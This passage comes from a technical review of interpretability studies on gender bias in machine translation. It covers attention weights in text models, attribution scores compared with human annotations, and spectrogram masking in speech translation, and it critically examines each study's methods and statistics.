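| OPUS-MT | 10% | 2% |
| NLLB-200 | 42% | 19% |
| mBART | 48% | 29% |

All three models translate the librarian correctly with both "he" and "she", but none of them writes *la meccanica* for a mechanic referred to as "she". A masculine default combined with stereotypes would produce this pattern, as it did for the nurse and the mechanic in the invented system.

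The mBART model succeeds in about 232 pairs with male-dominated occupations, so for this model Manna and colleagues go too far in concluding that feminine cues work only when the occupation is already associated with women.

### Where the models attend to the pronoun

The 2025 study then measures the attention from the occupation to the pronoun in each encoder head, averaged over the successful pairs. The decoder can also attend directly to the English pronoun while it generates the Italian noun, but Manna and colleagues found no notable patterns in that attention. This would make sense if the encoder had already passed the pronoun's gender on to the occupation, which the classifier results of Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest can happen.

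The sentences average about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the pronoun a weight of about 0.08. The researchers treat heads that give it a weight well above this level as potentially relevant. OPUS-MT has one such head, in the second of its six encoder layers. NLLB-200 and mBART each have at least two, in deeper layers.

In OPUS-MT and mBART, a few attention heads give feminine pronouns high weights, while masculine pronouns get weaker attention spread over more heads. In NLLB-200, some heads respond more to feminine pronouns and others to masculine ones. Manna and colleagues connect the concentrated attention on "she" with the masculine default, since a model that uses masculine forms by default needs a specific signal only for women.

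Every successful pair contains the same sentence with "he" and with "she", so different occupations can't explain the difference between the pronouns. But because most successes involve female-dominated occupations, "she" usually agrees with the stereotype in these sentences and "he" usually contradicts it. The researchers warn that they therefore can't fully separate the pronoun's gender from its agreement with the stereotype.

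If attention rose wherever a pronoun had to overcome a stereotype, "he" should get more attention in these sentences. It gets less in OPUS-MT and mBART, which hints that the masculine default explains the difference better than stereotypes do, although the OPUS-MT averages come from fewer than 100 pairs.

Manna and colleagues also observe that the two models with more widely distributed attention are more accurate, and suggest that handling gender in several layers may help. Three models are too few to support this, and these three also differ in their training and in their number of encoder heads (192 each in NLLB-200 and mBART, 48 in OPUS-MT).

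### More attention without better translations

The 2026 study avoids many of these differences by comparing three versions of one model. Llama 2 is a general-purpose language model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including sentences paired with their translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks. All three have 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with 32 attention heads in each layer.

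These models have no separate encoder. The English sentence and its Italian translation form one continuous text, so Manna and colleagues could directly measure attention to the English pronoun as the model wrote the Italian noun and its article. Masculine pronouns generally got less attention, as in 2025. The researchers then concentrated on feminine pronouns, and two attention heads in layer 15 stood out.

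| Measure | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the feminine cue, head 10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Attention to the feminine cue, head 25 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Minimal pair accuracy | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Share of successes in female-dominated occupations | 73.4% | 77.4% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy, masculine referents | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy, feminine referents | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
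| Prior bias, masculine share | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

The largest rise in attention came with no improvement in how the model translated gender. From Llama 2 to TowerBase, attention to the feminine cue rose by more than half in head 10, but minimal pair accuracy fell slightly and the masculine default stayed the same. From TowerBase to TowerInstruct, minimal pair accuracy tripled, but attention rose by only 0.02 in head 10 and not at all in head 25. An auditor who looked only at these two heads would conclude that TowerBase is similar to TowerInstruct, although TowerBase translates gender much like Llama 2.

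Manna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to connect the pronoun with the noun when it was trained on translations, and learned to use this connection during instruction tuning. They cite a 2019 finding by Choshen and colleagues that later training tends to amplify signals a model has already learned instead of adding new ones.

A simpler explanation that also fits the figures is that instruction tuning mainly weakened the masculine default. In the invented system described earlier, "mechanic … she" gets a total of −0.5 and comes out masculine. If the default were −0.4 instead of −1.0, the total would be +0.1 and the form would be feminine. "Mechanic … he" would still be masculine, so the system would pass the pair even though the pronoun's contribution had not changed. A weaker default would also fit TowerInstruct's lower prior bias and lower accuracy for men. Researchers could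 distinguish the two explanations by measuring how much swapping the pronoun changes the relative probability of the masculine and feminine forms in each model.

TowerInstruct's successes are much more evenly divided, at about 37 per cent of pairs with female-dominated occupations and 36 per cent of those with male-dominated ones. Its total is still slightly below mBART's, and Manna and colleagues conclude that the larger language models don't generally handle gender better than the dedicated translation models.

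### Checks on the attention weights

An attention head might attend to any pronoun whenever the model writes a word for a person. To test this, the researchers measured attention to the feminine pronoun while the model translated the word for the other person, to whom the pronoun does not refer.

| Model | Head 10: target noun | Head 10: second person | Head 25: target noun | Head 25: second person |
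|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| TowerBase | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| TowerInstruct | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The weights for the second person are far lower, so these heads distinguish between the two people, which minimal pair accuracy can't do. But the study doesn't report which gender the models gave the noun for the second person. Checking that noun in the translations, as Saunders and colleagues did for German, would give more direct evidence than the weights do.

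Manna and colleagues also checked whether the prompt affected the attention weights. TowerInstruct's prompt contains extra markers for the turns of a conversation, and these could take attention away from the sentence because the weights always add up to 1. They added up the attention to all the prompt tokens and found almost the same total for each model, but they don't report the totals for heads 10 and 25 separately. Attention rose most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, which had identical prompts, so the check matters only for TowerInstruct.

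### No comparison with failed pairs

Both studies analyse attention only in pairs that the model translated correctly. Manna and colleagues chose these pairs because the pronoun must have affected their translation. In 2026 they also limited the analysis to 195 pairs per model, the number that TowerBase got right. The attention figures for TowerBase therefore leave out almost 88 per cent of its pairs and don't show how much attention it gave to "she" when it got the gender wrong.

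The published averages therefore fit two opposite interpretations of the main result. If the weight in head 10 was also about 0.17 in TowerBase's failed pairs, the model attended to the pronoun without using it properly, as Manna and colleagues suggest. If the weight in those pairs was only 0.05, attention separates successes from failures quite well, and the rise after Llama 2 occurred only in sentences that the model could already translate. In that case, there would be no reason to expect minimal pair accuracy to improve.

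The successful pairs also differ between models. More than three quarters of TowerBase's involve female-dominated occupations, compared with half of TowerInstruct's. The paper reports using the same number of pairs for each model, but doesn't say they were the same pairs. Part of the small rise from 0.17 to 0.19 could therefore come from a different mix of sentences.

One could sort all the sentences with "she" into correct and incorrect translations and average the weights for each group. That would settle part of this question, but it wouldn't show that attention caused the difference in translation. Manna and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and in 2025 they recommended experiments that intervene inside the model.

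### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagreed about what attention weights can explain long before anyone applied them to these pairs. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that weights which explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace tested this mainly on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word, in tasks such as classifying film reviews. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when the researchers moved the attention to "was". The correlations were higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in simpler models that don't mix information between words before applying attention.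 Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the mismatch. The same problem arises when "The" contains information about the gender of "she".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second condition. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace changed the weights by hand, separately for each text. The film reviews average 179 words and the model predicts only one number for each, so many combinations of weights will produce the same answer. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

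Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that the learned weights contain useful information by giving them to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. However, they accept that such alternative models exist for some tasks, and they advise against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. This concession matters more here than the usefulness of the weights, because an auditor who wants to know why a translation is masculine needs a faithful account.

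Neither paper tested translation, where attention matters more. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that translation quality falls sharply when all the attention weights are equal, while many text classifiers barely change. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested a German–English LSTM in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. At each step they replaced the attention weights with ones that no longer favoured the same source word. At least one of three such replacements left the output unchanged for 68 per cent of function words, such as "the" and "of", and for 21 per cent of content words. The model still translated *verfügbar* as "accessible" when that German word got no attention.

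These percentages are minimums, because other replacements might have preserved more words. The result for function words is a reason for caution in studies of gender in translation, since the Italian articles *il* and *la* are function words and often determine the gender. But English articles don't mark gender, so an Italian article may depend more on the source sentence than "the" does.

Bastings and Filippova conclude that researchers who want to know which input words mattered should use gradients or occlusion. These methods follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, after the positions have exchanged information. Bastings and Filippova still consider it reasonable to study what attention heads do. By this standard, attention weights can properly be used to show that two heads distinguish between the people in a sentence,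 as in the 2026 finding, but not to infer how much a model relies on the pronoun.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2026 gender study, found raw attention to be unreliable. It tested the language model BERT on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose the right form 96 per cent of the time, so it must have used the determining word. Raw attention weights highlighted that word less well than random scores did, while value zeroing highlighted it much better. The weak attention to "he" in the Italian studies is therefore poor evidence that the models make little use of it. The BERT scores describe whole layers, though, and a single specialised head could be more informative.

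Switching to gradients might not have given a more reliable answer. *ICE* (2026), which tests explanations for language models, found that the explanations did worse than chance in 18 of 56 English set-ups that deleted words. Most of these 18 involved gradients, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. Attanasio and colleagues' control word, "The", got suspiciously high scores in the same position.

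In 2025 Manna and colleagues proposed forcing models to give gender cues a minimum amount of attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried something similar with articles, prepositions and punctuation in general language models. They raised the attention to these words by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models, and the larger one showed early signs of harm. More attention hadn't brought better results with TowerBase either. But Dangal and Shakya didn't test pronouns, and they changed every head at once, so strengthening one well-chosen head might still help.

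## English to German with no gender cue: which context words matter

Minimal pairs need a pronoun to swap, and many ordinary sentences have none. For example, "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable" does not specify the writer's gender. Even without a pronoun, other words can suggest a gender. A reader of "The patient went into labour" will picture a woman.

In *What Triggers my Model?* (December 2025, extended to Spanish in March 2026), Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems looked for the context words that affect a system's choice of gender. They compared attribution scores with the words that people said had shaped their own impression of the person. They couldn't compare the scores with accuracy, as Attanasio and colleagues did, because most of their sentences have no correct gender.

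### Sixty sentences and a hand-made alternative

The study uses 60 English sentences from real texts. The sentences average about 20 words each, and the set contains 48 different target nouns. For an earlier project, 20 people read each sentence and marked every word they thought could affect the person's gender. They could mark as many words as they liked, or none.

OPUS-MT translated the sentences into German, and the first author rewrote each translation with the opposite gender. The researchers then computed a contrastive gradient at the first word where the two versions differ, such as *der* versus *die*. Using the first differing word avoids the problem in the Dutch example, where an already generated masculine noun influenced the pronoun after it.

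*What Triggers my Model?* describes each word's score as a measure of how much the word raises the probability of the chosen form and lowers that of the alternative. But the score is a gradient norm, so it has no sign and can't show which form the word made more likely.

The researchers scaled the scores in each sentence to add up to 1, then discarded punctuation, articles and similar words, the end-of-sentence marker, and the target noun. The end marker had been among the highest-scoring items, much as "The" had scored suspiciously high in the Spanish and German experiments. Discarding the target noun matters more, because the results then leave out any influence the noun itself had, such as the word "counselor" leading OPUS-MT to make a counsellor masculine. The study therefore can't show how much occupational stereotypes contributed.

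### From scores to a list of words

One sentence is about helping a "scotch maker" to "engage more deeply with a consumer" who might otherwise throw the bottle away. The target noun is "consumer". The three highest-scoring words are "scotch" (0.0791), "maker" (0.0750) and "engage" (0.0522). If the total were split evenly over the sentence's 30 words, each would score about 0.03.

Nothing in these numbers indicates where influence ends, so the researchers tried four rules for calling a word salient.

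| Rule | Setting | Salient words |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word only | – | scotch |
| Highest-scoring share of the words | 10% | scotch, maker |
| Minimum score | 0.06 | scotch, maker |
| Minimum score | 0.08 | none |
| Fewest words that reach a share of the total score | 20% | scotch, maker, engage |

The scores for "Scotch" and "maker" differ by only 0.004, but the first rule counts one as an influence and the other as irrelevant. Words in long sentences are less likely to reach a minimum score, because the same total of 1 is divided among more words. The last rule adapts to each sentence, and the researchers used it for their further analysis.

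They tried 26 settings and favoured those whose salient words best matched the words people had marked. This is a reasonable way to find the closest match with people, but it can't identify the words that influenced the system, because a cut-off may score better by leaving out influential words that no human noticed. A cut-off based on the system's behaviour would depend on how much the output changes when the selected words are hidden or replaced.

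### The overlap with human judgements

The overlap is the share of salient words that at least one annotator marked. Words that annotators marked but that scored low don't reduce it. The table shows the German results for some of the settings, first with the salient words of all sentences pooled and then as an average of the per-sentence results.

| Rule | Setting | Overlap, pooled | Overlap, average per sentence |
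|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word only | – | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Highest-scoring share of the words | 5% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Highest-scoring share of the words | 25% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Minimum score | 0.01 | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Minimum score | 0.06 | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Minimum score | 0.10 | 79.1% | 63.9% |
| Share of the total score | 15% | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Share of the total score | 20% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
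| Share of the total score | 50% | 73.2% | 75.3% |

The main result in the December version is 83.3 per cent, which is 1.7 percentage points higher than taking the top word, the equivalent of one sentence in 60. Even the best setting for the minimum score depends on the averaging method. It is 0.06 when results are averaged per sentence and 0.10 when words are pooled. At 0.10, the per-sentence average drops sharply, apparently because a sentence with no salient words counts as zero, as the scotch sentence would.

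The March version reports 85.1 per cent, the mean of 80.6 per cent for German and 89.7 per cent for Spanish at the 15 per cent setting. At that setting, only 72 of the 1,055 words are salient for German, little more than one per sentence.

When the researchers counted only words that at least two annotators had marked, the best German overlap fell to 68.3 per cent. They attribute the fall to having fewer marked words to match. By the same reasoning, the larger number of marked words behind the higher figure made a match easier.

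### How often a random word would match

Neither version gives the overlap expected by chance, which could be considerable with 20 annotators. After the exclusions, the average sentence has about 18 words. If each annotator marked one word at random, together they would mark about 68 per cent of the words at least once and 31 per cent at least twice. Real annotators tend to choose some of the same words, so their marks would cover less of the sentence, but some also marked more than one word, which would increase the coverage.

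The appendix to the March version allows a rough estimate of the share of all words that somebody marked. Most words in a sentence of ordinary length should pass a minimum score as low as 0.01. At that setting, the overlap is 53.3 per cent for German and 52.2 per cent for Spanish, so somebody had marked about half of the words that passed. The share for all words may be a little lower, because words scoring below 0.01 are probably less likely to have been marked.

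By that estimate, a random word from each of the 60 sentences would match the human marks about 32 times, or 53 per cent of the time. In German, the top-scoring word matched 49 times. With 60 sentences, this difference is unlikely to be luck, so the scores and the human marks are related. But the high chance level makes the system's agreement with people look less impressive.

The researchers did correct the annotators' own agreement for chance. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and describe it as only fair. The same kind of correction to the system's overlap would give

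(0.817 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533) ≈ 0.61

The two figures measure different things. The system needs to match only one of the 20 annotators, so the figures don't mean that the system agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

Random words are also a weak baseline. People probably have little reason to mark "also" or "with", and the salient words are mostly nouns and verbs. Picking any noun or verb near the target noun might match human marks nearly as often as the attribution scores do, without using the translation system at all. Someone could test this with the published data.

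The stricter overlap of 68.3 per cent may be the better evidence. Far fewer words can have marks from two people than from one, so its chance level should be much lower. But without that chance level, nobody can tell which of the two results is further above chance.

The overlap between German and Spanish also suggests that the scores aren't just noise. German has 72 salient words and Spanish has 67, and about half of them are the same. Two random selections of those sizes from 1,055 words would share about five. But the overlap could reflect the English sentence's structure rather than ideas about gender, since the same words are close to the target noun in both cases.

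### Closer words, and more verbs

The kinds of word that score highly differ from the kinds that people mark. In the March version, verbs make up 31.9 per cent of the salient words for German and nouns 29.2 per cent. Both, especially verbs, are more common among the salient words than in the sentences as a whole. The human annotators were most affected by proper nouns, followed by adjectives, nouns, verbs, pronouns and adverbs. Some of this difference may come from how people marked phrases. "Making fun of me", for example, counts as four words from four word classes.

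The system's salient words are also closer to the target noun than the words humans marked. The researchers measured distance in grammatical links, so a verb is one link from its subject. For German, 42 per cent of the salient words are one link away and 25 per cent are two. (The December version gives 60, 40 and 15 per cent for the first three distances, which can't be shares of the same total.) The human-marked words are spread fairly evenly over distances of one to six links, with three the most common.

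The researchers conclude that people use broader context than the system does. But the words people marked have roughly the same spread as all the words in the sentences, as one would expect if 20 people together had marked a large part of every sentence. The researchers are therefore comparing about one word per sentence from the system with a much longer combined list from the annotators. A fairer comparison would use only the word that most annotators marked.

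The system's preference for nearby verbs may also have a grammatical cause, because German articles change with case and the verb helps determine the case. The study appears to attribute a plain difference between the probabilities of two words, such as *der* and *die*, which has the weakness that Conti and colleagues identified. A verb that makes any article, or a particular case, more likely at that point could therefore get a high score without affecting gender.

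A few of the salient words that nobody marked are hard to connect with gender. They include numbers, the surname "Oreskovich", and two words in which the system failed to recognise an apostrophe. The researchers suggest that unusual tokens influence the system more. Another possibility is that unusual tokens simply have large gradients.

### The same words, a different gender

OPUS-MT chose the masculine in 53 of the 60 German translations (88.3 per cent) and the feminine in seven. A majority of annotators judged the person to be a woman in 20 of the sentences (33.3 per cent). Even if all seven feminine translations were among those 20, OPUS-MT used the masculine for at least 13 people whom most annotators took for women. The Spanish translations were similar, with 50 masculine, eight feminine and two that used a noun with one form for both genders, such as *amante* ("lover").

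These figures limit what the overlap can show. A word may affect both the system and the reader, but a masculine default can still determine the translation, as in the invented "mechanic … she" sentence. The same could happen in the sentence about the patient. "Labour" would have a high score and people would have marked it, so the overlap would be perfect even if the system wrote the masculine *der Patient*.

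The same word could also suggest different genders to the annotators and the system. Even if "scotch" makes readers think of a man, its unsigned score would be equally high if it had made the system more likely to choose a feminine translation of "consumer". The December version concludes that people and models "seem to be influenced by very similar contexts", which the scores support only in the sense that both often highlight the same words. The March version softens this to "relatively similar", and when *What Triggers my Model?* appeared at a conference in May 2026, its abstract called the study exploratory.

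The researchers state that they don't claim to give a faithful explanation of bias in translation models. Their overlap measures plausibility, or agreement with people. When a sentence contains a gender cue, this agreement suggests that the system used the right evidence. But most of these sentences contain no such evidence, and the annotators were recording their assumptions. If the scores were faithful, a high overlap would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the system shares people's stereotypes.

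A simpler comparison, which requires no attribution, would address bias more directly. For each sentence, a researcher could compare the relative probability of the feminine form with the share of annotators who imagined a woman. A strong correlation would show that context shifts the system in the same direction as people, even where the masculine form remains more likely. Signed attribution scores could then help identify the words responsible.

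### Checking first whether context matters

The researchers scaled every sentence's scores to the same total, so each sentence has a highest-scoring word even if the context made almost no difference. This may be common, since so many of the translations are masculine. For example, the system might have used a masculine noun for "consumer" in any sentence, in which case "scotch" had a negligible influence despite scoring highest.

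*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, a procedure that deals with this in two steps. It first checks whether context in earlier sentences affects the translation, then explains any effect it finds.

The first step identifies the output words that depend on the context. The model translates a sentence together with the sentences before it. The procedure then removes the earlier sentences, makes the model reproduce the same translation, and compares the probability of each word in the two conditions. One possible measure is

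difference = p(word | sentence, context) − p(word | sentence)

where the words already written are the same in both cases. If the difference is large enough, the procedure classifies the word as sensitive to context.

The second step traces only those words back to the context words that caused them. In one English–French example, the model writes *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* ("Are they at the hotel?") when it has the context. Without the context, but with *Sont-* already written, it continues with the masculine *ils*. The procedure therefore scores each word in the earlier sentences by how much it contributes to the contrast between *elles* and *ils*, and keeps the words with high scores. An English–Italian example links the feminine *alla pastorella* ("to the shepherdess") to an earlier "she".

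The first step is a behavioural test, which provides evidence that there is something to explain. The study of the 60 sentences lacks this evidence. The contrast also comes from the model itself, whereas a hand-made alternative may be a form that the model would hardly ever produce.

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on 650 English–French examples in which people had marked the words that depend on context and the words that explain them. Most of the examples concern pronouns such as "it" and "they", whose French forms depend on the gender of an earlier noun. The models needed extra training to handle these examples. The smaller OPUS-MT model produced the expected word in 14 per cent of one set of 250 examples before training with context and in 81 per cent afterwards.

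These annotations have a firmer basis than impressions of a consumer's gender, because the earlier noun usually determines which French pronoun is right. But they too measure plausibility, and the researchers avoid the term "faithfulness" because others use it ambiguously. PECoRe still has the threshold problem, because it needs one cut-off for the output words and another for the context words. A word can also depend on context for reasons other than gender.

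*What Triggers my Model?* suggests PECoRe as a next step. It would need some adaptation, because the relevant context is in the same sentence as the target noun, and deleting it would leave a fragment. Replacing "scotch" with "soap" would keep the sentence grammatical. If the swap did not change the balance between the masculine and feminine forms of "consumer", "scotch" would not belong on the list of context words that matter, whatever its attribution score.

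Such tests also need more than 60 sentences. In *Explaining GAND*, Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues (June 2026) introduced a benchmark of natural English sentences with ambiguous gender, intended for many target languages and translation systems. They applied contrastive attribution to a subset in two languages, again with hand-made alternatives. With a shared set of sentences, researchers can run both the replacement test and the attribution on the same material and check whether the words with the highest scores are the ones whose replacement changes the gender.

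## Speech translation: hiding the sounds that matter most

Speech gives a translation system evidence that a written sentence lacks. When an English speaker says "I have become a student", the words don't specify gender, but an Italian translation normally needs *diventato* for a man or *diventata* for a woman. The system may use the speaker's voice to choose, default to the masculine, follow a stereotype about the topic, or combine these.

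A direct system translates from the audio, so it has access to the speaker's voice. A cascade first transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, which contains no trace of how the speaker sounded. *Gender in Danger?* (2020) introduced MuST-SHE, a benchmark of gendered translations, and found that direct systems handled words about the speaker better than cascades did, despite lower overall quality. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 newer systems and still found cascades the most reliable overall, so a system can translate well without access to the speaker's voice.

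MuST-SHE contains English clips from TED talks, with Spanish, French and Italian translations. Each speaker's gender label comes from their public profile, and a translation is correct if its gendered words match that label. A system that relied on the voice would do well on this test but could misgender some transgender speakers and people with vocal impairments. The researchers discussed below study what systems do with the voice but don't recommend using it.

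### Scoring the parts of a recording

Earlier experiments scored words, but *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti and colleagues, September 2025) scores parts of a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a recording has at each moment and frequency. Its method has five steps.

1. The system translates the clip. The researchers take the gendered word it wrote, such as *curiosa* ("curious"), and the opposite form, *curioso*, which MuST-SHE supplies.
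2. A program divides the spectrogram into about 2,000 to 3,000 small regions that follow the patterns of intensity in the sound.
3. The program makes 20,000 masked copies of the spectrogram. In each copy, every region has a one-in-two chance of being blank.
4. For each copy, the system computes new probabilities for both forms, and the program calculates how far the chosen form's share has fallen.
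5. The program averages these changes for each region. A region scores highly if hiding it tends to move the choice towards the other gender.

If *curiosa* has 90 per cent of the two forms' combined probability before masking and 60 per cent after, the change in step 4 is 0.30.

Hiding half the recording at once makes the input very unnatural, but it suits this problem because every word carries the speaker's voice. If only one region were hidden at a time, the rest of the recording would still contain the same evidence, and each region might appear unimportant.

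A simple difference between the two probabilities gives high scores to sounds that affect the word as a whole, whatever its gender. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring regions, translated again and measured **coverage**, the percentage of cases in which the system still writes either the masculine or the feminine form of the word. When they used the simple difference for French, coverage fell below 20 per cent after they deleted just 2 per cent of the spectrogram, because they had mostly deleted sounds the system needed to produce the word at all. When they used the share, coverage was still above 30 per cent after they deleted 20 per cent of the spectrogram.

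### Deleting sounds until the gender changes

The second measure, the **flip rate**, is how often the gender changes among the words still covered. Deleting the top 5 per cent of the spectrogram turned more than 70 per cent of the covered feminine forms into masculine ones in French, and over 60 per cent in Spanish and Italian. Masculine forms changed much less often, and their flip rate levelled off at about 30 per cent in French.

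These percentages leave out every word that disappeared from the translation. If half the feminine words still appeared after the deletion and 70 per cent of those switched gender, the deletion would have changed the gender of only 35 per cent of the original words.

A flip test is still better evidence than how a saliency map looks, because it checks the scores against the system's behaviour. But it needs a comparison with random deletion, which neither this study nor its successor reports. The comparison matters most for feminine forms. If a system defaults to the masculine whenever the recording is unclear, damaging any part of the recording could turn a feminine form into a masculine one. That default would not explain flips from masculine to feminine, so those flips, though fewer, are stronger evidence.

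### Training data, default and voice

Two months later, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* to find out how systems choose the speaker's gender. They studied a multilingual Transformer and a set of Conformers, one for each language pair, which use a different kind of speech encoder. All were trained only on MuST-C, a public collection of translated TED talks. None of these models is state of the art, but the researchers could inspect all of the training data, which is rarely possible with newer systems.

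The two designs differ greatly in how well they match the speaker's gender. The last column is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100, which equals the difference between how often a system uses feminine forms for women and how often it uses them for men.

| System | Language | Accuracy: women | Accuracy: men | Difference in feminine forms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Spanish | 80.6% | 91.4% | 72 |
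| Transformer | French | 77.4% | 91.9% | 69 |
| Transformer | Italian | 77.1% | 94.4% | 71 |
| Conformer | Spanish | 39.2% | 76.7% | 16 |
| Conformer | French | 49.8% | 72.5% | 22 |
| Conformer | Italian | 46.4% | 75.8% | 22 |

Differences in what the women and men in MuST-SHE say could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the gap is 70 points in the Transformer and only about 20 in the Conformers.

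The first possible influence was the training data, where the masculine form accounted for an average of 68 to 72 per cent of a word's occurrences. The Transformer did not simply copy the more frequent form of each word. Of the feminine forms it wrote, 173 of 197 in Spanish, 130 of 152 in French and 140 of 152 in Italian were less frequent in the training data than their masculine counterparts.

Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general masculine prevalence instead of associations with particular words. Their counts rule out pure copying but can hardly separate these two kinds of learning, because the masculine form was more frequent in over 90 per cent of cases. In the 109 cases where the feminine was more frequent, the Transformer produced the feminine 53 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the rest, so individual words may still have some influence.

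To isolate the default, the researchers replaced everything the decoder receives from the audio with zeros. This leaves the internal language model, which predicts each word only from the translation so far. It gave the masculine form an average share of 0.73 to 0.81 in the Transformer, depending on the language, and about 0.64 in the Conformers.

Even this measure can be influenced by the speaker's voice. The system had access to the recording when it wrote the earlier words of the translation, so a feminine adjective near the start can signal the speaker's gender when a later word is predicted. This may be why the Transformer's internal language model favoured the masculine less strongly (0.58 to 0.71) where the full system wrote a feminine form.

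The audio often overrode the default. For about three quarters of the feminine forms the Transformer produced, its internal language model gave the masculine form a higher probability. In one clip, the internal language model gave *diventato* a share of 0.85, but with the audio restored, *diventata* had 0.99. The Conformers had a weaker masculine default but misgendered women far more often. Their choices also followed the internal language model more closely, with a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65, against 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer. The strength of the default therefore doesn't predict how often a system misgenders women, because a system with a strong default can still use the audio to override it.

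### The word "I"

To test the role of the audio, the researchers deleted between 1 and 20 per cent of the highest-scoring parts of each spectrogram. This flipped the gender in 37 to 47 per cent of examples.

| Examples whose gender flipped | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, all | 40.7% | 46.8% | 37.0% |
| Transformer, feminine forms | 60.8% | 66.7% | 52.2% |
| Transformer, masculine forms | 19.2% | 24.9% | 21.1% |
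| Conformer, all | 41.1% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| Conformer, feminine forms | 47.5% | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Conformer, masculine forms | 33.6% | 37.6% | 41.3% |

Conti and colleagues looked for the highest-scoring word in each flipped example. In the Transformer, this was "I" or another word for the speaker, such as "I'm", "my" or "me", in 45 per cent of the flipped Spanish examples, 43 per cent of the French and 54 per cent of the Italian. Calculated from the published totals, the figures for examples that did not flip are about 24, 28 and 35 per cent. Other words that often scored highest, such as "and" and "was", tended to be next to "I", and the program that matched sounds to words may have placed the boundary slightly wrong.

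The researchers interpret "I" as the spoken equivalent of "he" or "she". The word has no gender, but the speaker's voice can indicate one, and "I" links that voice to the person being described. Using the word this way would be a sensible strategy, and the evidence for it is clearer in the more accurate system. In the Conformers, a word for the speaker ranked highest in only 15 to 20 per cent of flipped examples, and in Italian the figure was no higher than across all examples.

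The high scores have two other possible explanations. Hiding "I" removes the word as well as the voice, so the scores may reflect the loss of a word that shows whom "curious" describes, rather than the loss of evidence about how that person sounds. "I" also tends to come early in a sentence, and another study of the same Transformer, discussed below, found that information about the speaker's gender is easiest to extract near the start of a clip. The system might rely on early sounds, whatever the word. Comparing "I" with other words in the same position would test this.

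The researchers had also expected pitch to matter most. Its main frequencies lie between 80 and 350 hertz, but the highest scores were between 350 and 2,500 hertz, the range of the formants. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels, and they are higher on average in women's voices than in men's. The scores likewise peaked at higher frequencies for feminine forms than for masculine ones.

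This weakens the assumption that pitch alone determines the gender and suggests that altering pitch would not be enough to remove the effect of the voice. Pitch may still matter, though, because nearly every flip also involved hiding something in the pitch range, and pitch affects the spacing of the overtones at higher frequencies. Formants also identify vowels, so some of their high scores may come from recognising words such as "I".

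### What a flip establishes

A flip proves that the hidden part of the recording, as a whole, affected the gender in that example. It doesn't prove that each region in it mattered, or that the voice was the reason. This matters for the Conformers, whose use of feminine forms differs far less between women and men than the Transformer's, but whose examples flipped about as often. Many of their choices between feminine and masculine forms may have been so close that almost any change to the input could reverse them.

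The check also leaves most examples unexplained. Of the Transformer's 1,152 examples across the three languages, about 480 flipped and 670 did not. The check can't distinguish between four possible reasons for a failed flip. The system may have used a default that no sound triggers, or the evidence may have been spread so widely that enough remained after a fifth of the spectrogram was hidden. The deletion may also have removed the word itself, or the scores may have picked out the wrong sounds.

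The missing examples are the ones that matter most for a bias audit. When the system misgenders a woman, it gives her a masculine form, and only 19 to 25 per cent of the Transformer's masculine forms flipped. Roughly two thirds of the flipped examples were feminine forms, most of which were presumably correct. The finding about "I" therefore mainly describes how the system correctly uses feminine forms for women. As in the Italian attention studies, researchers know less about the system's errors than about its correct translations.

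### The same words in two voices

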